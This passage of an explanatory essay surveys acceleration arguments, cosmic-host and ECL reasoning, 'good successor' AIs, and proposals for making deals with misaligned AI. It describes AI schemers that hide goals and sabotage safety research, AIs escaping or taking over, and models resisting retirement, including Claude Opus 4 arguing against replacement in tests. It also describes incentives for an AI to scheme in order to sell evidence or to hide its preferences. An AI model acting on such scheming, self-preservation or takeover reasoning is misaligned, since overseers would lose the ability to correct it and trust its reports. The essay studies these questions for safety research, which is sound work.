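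A century is negligible on an astronomical timescale, so a delay of that length would in itself matter mainly if the host cares about those who are alive before superintelligence arrives. About 5% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, and about 60 million of them die each year. (Bostrom calls this 1.4% of the people alive today, but it is closer to 0.7%.) A year's delay would therefore affect about one in 2,700 of all the people who have ever lived. It could affect a larger share of digital minds. If their number doubles every year, pausing AI progress for a year just before superintelligence could more than double the total time such minds had lived before it arrived. If we are in a simulation, the people alive now might be a larger share of everyone who had really lived, but the simulator might also be able to continue the lives of people who had died.

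Bostrom gives more weight to the risk that we never build superintelligence. During a long delay, a war or an engineered disease could cause human extinction. A government could also use AI to detect and suppress dissent so effectively that society permanently stopped changing. Racing to build superintelligence could itself cause a catastrophic war, but he thinks most delays would make it more likely that we never build it.

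Some delays are much riskier than others. Bostrom compares two pauses of six months:

- One developer is about a year ahead of its closest competitor. When it discovers how to build superintelligence, it voluntarily waits six months to check its safety mechanisms.
- Shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models for six months.

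The developer's pause will probably end on its own, because competitors will eventually catch up. The worldwide ban could last much longer than six months, since public hostility to AI might harden and the agencies enforcing it might gain power. Bostrom therefore thinks the host would worry more about the ban. Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 was more like the developer's pause, although Anthropic was nowhere near a year ahead.

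The least certain effect of delay is on what the superintelligence will be like. More time might allow people to solve the alignment problem, but it might also let them accumulate more computing power. AI would then improve more suddenly when they used it, which could make alignment harder. It is also unclear whether the host would prefer an AI with human goals to one with other goals.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a cooperative superintelligence is worth 100 to the host, a hostile one is worth −100 and none is worth 0. Suppose also that, without a delay, there is a 90% chance that we build a superintelligence and a 60% chance that it is cooperative if we do, and that a delay reduces the chance that we build one to 85%.

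| | Chance of building it | Chance that it is cooperative | Expected value to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90% | 60% | 18 |
| Delay makes it less cooperative | 85% | 55% | 8.5 |
| Delay doesn't change its character | 85% | 60% | 17 |
| Delay makes it more cooperative | 85% | 65% | 25.5 |

With these figures, a five-point change in the chance of cooperation matters far more than a five-point change in the chance of building the system. Bostrom bases his case for a short timeline on the effect whose direction is clearer, but the effect whose direction he finds unclear could easily outweigh it.

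He also says that the host may prefer us to solve the alignment problem first, provided that waiting does not make permanent failure much more likely and that the resulting system is reasonably friendly to the host. Human goals may suit the host because they are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. A misaligned AI might want as many galaxies as possible, which would make it a worse neighbour. The host might still welcome such an AI if most of the host's members were misaligned AIs with the same goal. But if misaligned AIs usually want different things, the host would have reason to prefer an aligned one.

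Bostrom's argument gives people some reason to oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it gives an individual almost no reason to speed up its arrival. The host would hardly notice a difference of a year, let alone the third of a second that $1,000 might buy. If people could use a short pause to make the system more cooperative, the host would probably want them to pause.

### Testing language models on cosmic norms

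Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand cosmic norms better than we do. Nobody can test this yet, but in early 2026 a researcher published preliminary results on how current language models respond to the idea of a cosmic host.

The researcher began with a short constitution, a document that tells a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Several AI "delegates" with different philosophical views proposed amendments, which another model combined into two versions of the constitution. One version assumed a 10% chance that the host and its norms exist, and the other a 90% chance. Models following each version then faced 30 AI-written moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, one answer favoured human welfare, another reducing suffering, and another the host.

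OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally put reducing suffering first, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and chose the host's side more often under the 90% constitution. A constitution that explicitly appealed to evidential cooperation with distant agents seemed to change behaviour most.

The researcher also had pairs of identical models discuss the host for about 20 rounds. Claude 3 Opus drifted into blissful, mystical conversation, though one copy noticed this and returned to serious analysis. Later models did not drift this way. Some models objected that talk of a cosmic host could distract people from political questions about what they want from superintelligence.

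These results count slightly against the idea that more capable minds naturally converge on one set of cosmic norms, because leading models from three companies gave different answers. But the models' training could easily explain the differences, and newer models have since replaced all three. The dilemmas also resembled stories that the models had probably read. The results aren't evidence about whether a host exists, and the test included no question about whether people should speed up AI.

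### From one copy to a large universe

Bostrom's host has power over things we care about, but distant agents without such power could also matter, just because they reason as we do. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld took the reasoning by which two copies cooperate under EDT and extended it to agents throughout a very large universe. His proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is to promote the values of distant agents who reason like us, because our doing so is evidence that they promote ours.

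The argument has four steps:

1. In a large enough universe, a huge number of agents face choices like ours and think about them in similar ways.
2. Even if another agent isn't an exact copy of you, your decision to help others can be weak evidence that it will do the same.
3. Weak evidence about many agents adds up. If your decision makes each of a billion agents one in 1,000 more likely to help others, you should expect a million more of them to do so.
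4. These agents may have different goals, and some of them may be able to advance your goals cheaply.

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* concludes that we plausibly should promote the values of other agents who practise ECL whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can promote our own.

Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* uses the example of clippers, agents that want only paperclips, and staplers, agents that want only staples. Where the clippers live, paperclips cost $6 each to make and staples cost $1 each. Where the staplers live, both cost $6 each.

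Suppose each agent has $60. Without a deal, each clipper makes 10 paperclips and each stapler makes 10 staples. Under one possible deal, each clipper spends $24 making 24 staples and the rest making six paperclips, while each stapler spends all $60 making 10 paperclips.

Finnveden assumes that when one agent follows the deal, every other agent of the same kind becomes 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and every agent of the other kind becomes 10 points more likely. If there are 1,000 others of each kind, the expected results are:

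| Who decides to follow the deal | Extra followers of the same kind | Extra followers of the other kind | Gain | Loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clipper | 200 | 100 | 1,000 paperclips | 804 paperclips | 196 paperclips |
| A stapler | 200 | 100 | 2,400 staples | 2,010 staples | 390 staples |

Both should follow the deal, although neither will ever see the goods the other kind makes. The deal would fail if there were only one clipper and one stapler, because the clipper would have to give up four paperclips for an extra 10% chance of gaining 10, and no other terms would suit them both.

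In a large universe, what matters is how much an agent's choice reveals about the other kind compared with her own kind. Finnveden finds that some mutually beneficial deal exists if

(*c*_AB × *c*_BA) ÷ (*c*_AA × *c*_BB) × (*g*_A × *g*_B) ÷ (*l*_A × *l*_B) > 1

A stands for the clippers and B for the staplers. *c*_AB is how much more likely a stapler is to follow the deal if a clipper does, and *c*_AA is the same figure for another clipper. *c*_BA and *c*_BB are the corresponding figures for a clipper and another stapler when a stapler follows the deal. Each side gains *g* from the other's help and loses *l* by giving help. In the example, the left side is 0.01 ÷ 0.04 × 6, or 1.5. The number of agents cancels out, so the result is the same for a thousand agents as for a trillion, as long as everyone agrees on the figures.

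### Whether ECL can guide anyone

The deal is sensitive to those guesses about correlation. If each agent's choice revealed five times as much about its own kind as about the other kind, the left side would fall to 6 ÷ 25, or 0.24, and no deal would be possible. In this example, a deal is possible only if each choice reveals less than about 2.4 times as much about the agent's own kind as about the other.

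In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) disagrees with supporters of ECL on this point. He doubts that ECL can guide the decisions of humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In that case, people who followed ECL would mostly do what they would have done anyway based on their own values.

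Finnveden is more hopeful but unsure. He notes that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever someone's values, which is a reason to expect people with different values to respond similarly. He thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. If the figure were exactly 10% for both clippers and staplers, they would need opportunities to help each other about 17 times as good as those in the example. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* offers another reason for optimism. A commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who practises ECL is a fairly natural idea, so many different agents might think of it.

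Nobody can settle the disagreement by observation, because the relevant agents are too far away to see. Whichever side is right, people who follow causal decision theory have no reason to act on the argument.

A selfish person also gains little from ECL. The clipper gains only because she cares about paperclips she will never see. A woman who wants to live longer or have $10 million gets neither if distant agents further her values in their own galaxies. To benefit, she has to care about what happens there, for example by wanting less suffering wherever it occurs. ECL can therefore support an altruistic case for building AI in a particular way, but it can't replace the reward for helpers in the acceleration argument.

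### Distant aliens and misaligned AI

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden works out what people who accept the idea should do differently. He calls the subject speculative and isn't particularly confident of any one claim. One of his main suggestions is to influence how AI built on Earth treats alien civilisations, including how it behaves if it is misaligned. For example, developers could try to make sure it isn't spiteful and is willing to compromise.

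He estimates how much ECL should increase the importance of such work in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. Let *f* be the average overlap between our values and those of a random civilisation that evolved elsewhere, so that without ECL, a benefit to that civilisation is worth *f* times as much to us as the same benefit to our own values. Let *s* be how strongly our decisions correlate with those of civilisations that don't share our values, compared with those that do. With ECL, the benefit is worth

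*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

Finnveden guesses that he has a one in three chance of ending up with simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, which a third of evolved civilisations might share. Otherwise he expects to have complex human values and to care about benefits to other civilisations 10% as much as benefits to his own. These guesses make *f* about 18%. He says he has almost no idea what *s* is, but tries one third.

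| Relative correlation with civilisations that don't share our values (*s*) | Value of benefiting a random civilisation | Increase due to ECL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | None |
| 1/20 | 22% | 1.2 times |
| 1/3 | 45% | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 100% | 5.6 times |

He guesses that, overall, ECL makes this work between 1.5 and 10 times as important. DiGiovanni's position would put the answer near the top of the table, where ECL makes hardly any difference.

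The more troubling question is whether we should also benefit misaligned AIs. If many distant civilisations lost control of their AI systems, those systems might now control much of the universe. If our decision to promote their values were evidence that they would promote ours, we would have some reason to care about what they want, and it would be less of a loss if a similar AI took over Earth.

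Finnveden discusses this further in "ECL with AI", but his summary is cautious. Misaligned AIs probably have minds less like ours than evolved aliens do, and they face different decisions, so our choices are weaker evidence of theirs. Many may not care about distant parts of the universe or accept ECL at all. He would be surprised if ECL gave the values of a random misaligned AI more than half the weight of our own, and he thinks preventing misalignment is probably still at least half as useful as it seemed before considering ECL.

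Even if we value a misaligned AI's goals half as much as our own, that does not justify rushing to build superintelligence. Suppose that building it a year earlier adds one percentage point to the risk that a misaligned AI takes control of Earth's share of the universe, which would otherwise serve our values for a billion years. The added risk reduces the expected value of that future by half a percent, while the extra year adds only a billionth, so the expected loss is about five million times the gain.

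A supporter of speed could answer that superintelligence would protect us from other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases. ECL slightly weakens this reply too. If humans died out, aliens might eventually settle some of the space we would have used, and ECL gives us more reason to value what they would do with it. Finnveden estimates that only about a third of that space is out of aliens' reach, and that intelligence has a two in three chance of evolving on Earth again. Together, these estimates imply that only about a tenth of the space would stay empty on average.

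Finnveden thinks it could be valuable to build AI that has some good qualities even if alignment fails, but he finds it very hard to tell which changes would please distant misaligned AIs and which would make things worse. Forethought's *Project Ideas* offers a reason that concerns our own AIs. If misaligned AIs escaped and humans still had a chance of defeating them, both sides might do better by reaching an agreement than by fighting.

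An AI that accepted ECL might also treat us better. Finnveden suggests that it could give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone, if enough distant agents wanted young civilisations to survive and cared more about this than about other uses of the same resources. But developers can't assume that their AI will accept ECL, since *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* showed that training can move a model towards CDT.

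### When an unaligned AI might be a good successor

In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, people should willingly hand the future to if they can't align AI reliably. He called such an AI a good successor, and he did not think an AI qualified merely by being conscious or deserving sympathy. He thought it as accurate to compare an AI to a corporation as to a child, the usual comparison among people who expect to be proud of whatever AI they create. The AI might spread through the universe pursuing some equivalent of profit.

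His case for handing over control to some unaligned systems starts from the golden rule. We would want aliens to treat us decently if they had power over us, so we should give weight to what they want when we have power over them. A considerate civilisation might prefer to give its planet to strangers if refusing to build any unaligned AI left it with a serious risk of extinction.

Christiano then described a stranger version, which he admitted was an implausible way to build AI. A civilisation simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear and form a society. When that society is nearly as advanced as its creators, they show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated beings would think much faster and be much harder to wipe out, so he expected them to face less danger than their creators.

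Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction if they keep control. On average, 900 survive. If each instead hands its planet to a simulated civilisation like one of the others, and the newcomers are safe, the civilisations in effect swap homes and all 1,000 kinds continue.

The plan fails if some civilisations accept new planets without giving up their own. Suppose only half are willing to hand over control, and they choose their successors at random.

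| Policy of the 500 generous civilisations | Planets that end up with generous civilisations | Planets that end up with selfish ones |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their own planets | 450 | 450 |
| Hand over to anyone | 250 | 700 |
| Hand over only to generous civilisations | 500 | 450 |

Christiano's solution was to test the simulated civilisation. Its creators hand over control if it would give its own planet to a suitable successor instead of risking extinction, and keep control otherwise. The test would take less computation if they simulated only the decisions that reveal how generous the civilisation is. The creators could examine the beings they were bargaining with before giving anything away, which a person trying to predict a future superintelligence can't do.

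If we are in such a simulation and our creators are testing us, they would be looking for a civilisation that gives control to a successor it has examined and found generous, when the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. A civilisation that rushed to build an AI it didn't understand would fail that test, so the possibility of being tested isn't a selfish reason to hand over control quickly. Christiano's reasoning supports working out in advance which systems would be good successors, and being ready to use one if alignment fails.

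## Open bargains with AI systems

People can only guess what a future superintelligence would reward, but they can talk to existing AI systems and make promises to them or to the more capable ones that companies will build next. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* describes this as an agenda for motivating AIs to act safely and usefully by offering them something in return. An aligned AI would help anyway, so the offers are mainly meant for AIs that turn out to be misaligned.

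### What each side offers

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the standard deal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They imagine a company in March 2028 whose AI does nearly all its software engineering and is a schemer, meaning that it hides its misaligned goals and acts strategically to protect them. The AI is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its work, but it quietly sabotages safety research that might expose its goals. In December the company deploys a more capable AI, which is also misaligned and eventually takes over.

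The company could have offered the first AI a deal. The AI would show that it was misaligned, stop the sabotage, contribute its best research ideas and report any security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would give money to a foundation set up to further that AI's interests. Once the company had checked part of the AI's work, the AI could spend some of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word.

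### Why a weak AI might accept

The first AI has few good alternatives. The company will soon replace it with a successor that may not share its goals. The first AI could secretly help the successor gain power and hope for a reward, which is the acceleration argument with an AI in place of the human helper. Stastny and colleagues think this is generally less promising than trading with people, because the AI can't reach an agreement with its successor in advance. They compare it to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, which has worked out well for some traitors and badly for others.

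Suppose the early AI has a 1% chance of seizing control of the future itself, and a later AI has a 30% chance. If the early AI helps, the later AI's chance falls to 20%. People promise the early AI 5% of whatever they end up with. The expected shares of the future are:

| | People | Early AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Deal, and people pay | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Deal, and people don't pay | 80% | 0% | 20% |

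People and the early AI both gain from the deal at the later AI's expense. But once the early AI has helped, people would do better by keeping everything. This is the same time inconsistency that makes a superintelligence's promises hard to believe. If the early AI sees a 50% chance that people will honor the deal, the deal is worth 2% of the future to it, twice what it could expect on its own. It should refuse if it puts the chance below 25%.

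An AI that could plausibly seize power is much harder to satisfy. If the early AI's own chance were 40%, and it still trusted people only half the time, they would have to promise it everything they had just to match that:

0.8 × 0.5 × 100% = 40%

An offer that large would also be harder to believe, so Stastny and colleagues focus on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control.

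This assumes that the AI always wants more. If it would be completely content with a thousandth of the future's resources, a promise of that thousandth would give it the same 40% chance of getting all it wanted. People could then make a deal with a fairly powerful AI by giving up almost none of those resources.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals depend on both sides being uncertain about the future. Once it is clear who will control the future, the winner has much less to gain by sharing it. But if AI improves very quickly, there may be little time when a system is capable enough to be worth paying and still too weak to take over.

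### Making a promise that an AI can believe

A company controls almost everything its AI sees. In *Making Credible Deals With AI*, Potham (2026) points out that the company could fake a foundation's website or forge a signed contract. Developers also routinely test models in made-up situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Finnveden suggests three policies to make offers to AIs more believable. One is for a company never to stage fake versions of situations in which it might want to make a real deal. Researchers would lose some useful experiments but could still test models in other invented situations. Another is to choose a particular phrase, always tell the truth when it appears in a conversation, and stop outside users from typing it.

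The third is to compensate any AI that helps people at its own expense, especially if someone deceived it. The AI would have to believe this promise, but if it did, it could treat every offer as genuine, because the company would try to make up its loss later if the offer turned out to be a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on Finnveden's proposal.

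There is some reason for optimism about bargaining with AI systems. An AI probably isn't very dangerous if developers can make it believe anything they like, and one that can tell truth from lies well enough to threaten them may also be able to recognise a real offer. But a dangerous AI could use the same knowledge to exploit the people bargaining with it.

An AI that believes the offer still can't legally enforce it, because the AI isn't a legal person and can't sign a contract. The foundation is one way to address this. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the AI, so the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the company. Stastny and colleagues expect that binding the trustees legally will be hard, so they want to choose people who care about the job. They also suggest setting up the foundation soon, so that future models' training data includes information about it.

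Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes another arrangement, based on a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil:

1. The AI names several people it trusts.
2. The company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and the company agrees to pay the person if the AI keeps its side of the deal.
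3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce this promise.
4. If the company doesn't pay, the person can sue, and has promised to spend any settlement as the AI asks.

Courts only have to enforce contracts between humans, which they already do. The AI still has to trust the people it names, but it can spread the risk by choosing several in different countries.

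Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to go further. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, including the right to own property and make contracts. They argue that without such rights, people and capable misaligned AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. For example, the payoffs might be:

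| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | People get 3, the AI gets 3 | People get 0, the AI gets 5 |
| People attack | People get 5, the AI gets 0 | People get 1, the AI gets 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. Now suppose rights allow the two sides to trade, and peaceful trade is worth an extra 4 to each. Peace is then worth 7, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5, so neither side wants to attack first. Peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

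The extra 4 also depends on each side having something the other needs. A superintelligence that could do all human work more cheaply might gain more by taking people's land and energy than by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest for AIs roughly as capable as humans. Nardo doubts that giving AIs legal rights is desirable or feasible, and suggests that an AI might not trust human courts to side with it against a human.

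### What an AI can promise in return

People also have to decide whether to trust the AI, and this depends on what they are buying.

| What the AI provides | When people can check it | Who has to keep the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it is misaligned | Usually at once | One copy, in one conversation |
| Honest work on safety research | Sometimes only years later | Often many copies |
| A promise not to seize power | Mostly in retrospect | Nearly every copy |

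A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a copy that accepts a deal may have no way to commit the others to it. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the model on documents about the deal so that the information reaches every copy. They also hope the AI will keep promises nobody can yet check, because it will receive most of its payment only if people stay in control.

A deal must benefit both sides, and each side needs at least some trust in the other. A generous offer can make up for weak trust, but not for a complete lack of it. The simplest way to need less trust is to keep deals short. In a short deal, the AI provides evidence that people can check the same day and receives something they can't easily take back, such as computing time that it uses immediately. If people keep many small promises, later AIs have more reason to believe a large one.

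Short-term deals appeal most to AIs that want something soon, and those AIs are less likely to try to take over the world. An AI with plans for the next billion years may not care about an afternoon of computing time. A company could offer it a share of the distant future, but no company has the authority to promise that on humanity's behalf.

Opening negotiations is risky for the AI. If it asks what it would get for admitting that it is misaligned, it has more or less admitted it. One solution is to tell every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that people learn nothing from the negotiation unless the model accepts a deal.

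### How this differs from the acceleration argument

A company can ask its AI what it wants, make an offer, and revise the offer if the AI refuses. The woman with $1,000 can't ask a future superintelligence what it would pay for, or whether it would pay at all.

In an open bargain, the company can also check some of what it receives, such as the AI's evidence, before it rewards the AI. People who help a future superintelligence have nothing left to withhold when it decides whether to reward them. The AI in an open bargain does face the risk that the company won't keep its promise, but the company has a reputation to protect because it will probably want to bargain with its next model too.

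Open bargains don't need threats, because an AI that declines can carry on as before. The line between an offer and a threat is less clear if the company offers something it ought to provide anyway. If a model really wanted its weights preserved (the learned numbers that make it the model it is), and storing them cost almost nothing, then threatening to delete them unless it cooperated would be hard to call an offer. Preserving them unconditionally would be kinder, but would leave the company with less to bargain with.

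These deals also don't give anyone a reason to build AI sooner. The company rewards the conduct of a system it has built or is about to build, and if that system reveals that it is misaligned, that is a reason to delay the next one.

### Anthropic's promises to retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic made the best-known promises to AI systems so far. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about how the company develops and uses future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

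Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no ethical way to object. Anthropic also wanted to help users who were attached to old models, preserve those models for research, and allow for the possibility that the models' preferences matter morally.

Anthropic tried out the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a support page.

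Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff review the essays but don't edit them. Paying users can still talk to the model, although Anthropic hasn't promised this for other models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still described restoring public access to past models as a hope.

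In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The steps remove one possible motive for resisting replacement and give later models some evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its word. They aren't quite bargains, since the models promised nothing in return.

Opus 3 also expressed the hope that its successors would be "even more capable, ethical, and beneficial to humanity", but it didn't mention how soon they should arrive. Anthropic had trained Opus 3, and the company acknowledges that the context of an interview and how much a model trusts Anthropic can bias the model's answers.

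### Whether models want anything

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested a real deal on Claude 3 Opus, which sometimes lied to experimenters when they gave it tasks it objected to. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that they let it object openly and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment shows that an honest offer can change what a model does, but not that the model was motivated by the payment.

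Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that a model doesn't need inner experiences for a deal to work, as long as it responds to incentives. A company still needs to know which incentives to offer. When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, the model replied that even it "can't certify its own wants".

Model preferences also change with training. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that many older Claude models were strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic trained them to be calmer about retirement, which it had said was part of the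 solution. In either case, a developer that can train a preference away may never need to satisfy it, and an AI that knows this has a reason to hide what it wants.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AIs have no innate preferences or underlying motivations, and that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. The first claim doesn't rule out deals, since Pan's approach requires only that an AI's behaviour responds to incentives. The risk of losing control is a more serious problem for Salib and Goldstein, because an AI that can own property can also accumulate power. The foundation that Stastny and colleagues propose carries less of this risk, because it would keep most of the money invested until society was stable, and its trustees could refuse to spend it in ways that endanger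 people.

Payments could also encourage the behaviour that people want to stop. Transformer gives the example of an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib adds that confessing may be a bad bargain for the AI, since its developer will probably modify it or stop using it. The company would have to pay enough to make up for that, which would also make false confessions more profitable.

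A commenter on Nardo's proposal objects that something has already gone badly wrong if safety depends on bribing an AI, and worries that individual researchers will start negotiating on their own. The commenter also thinks people are very unlikely to bargain successfully with systems that are excellent at manipulation. Another commenter suggests withholding payment until people are confident they can detect and stop a dangerous AI. That would make a mistake less harmful, but the AI would have to trust people for much longer.
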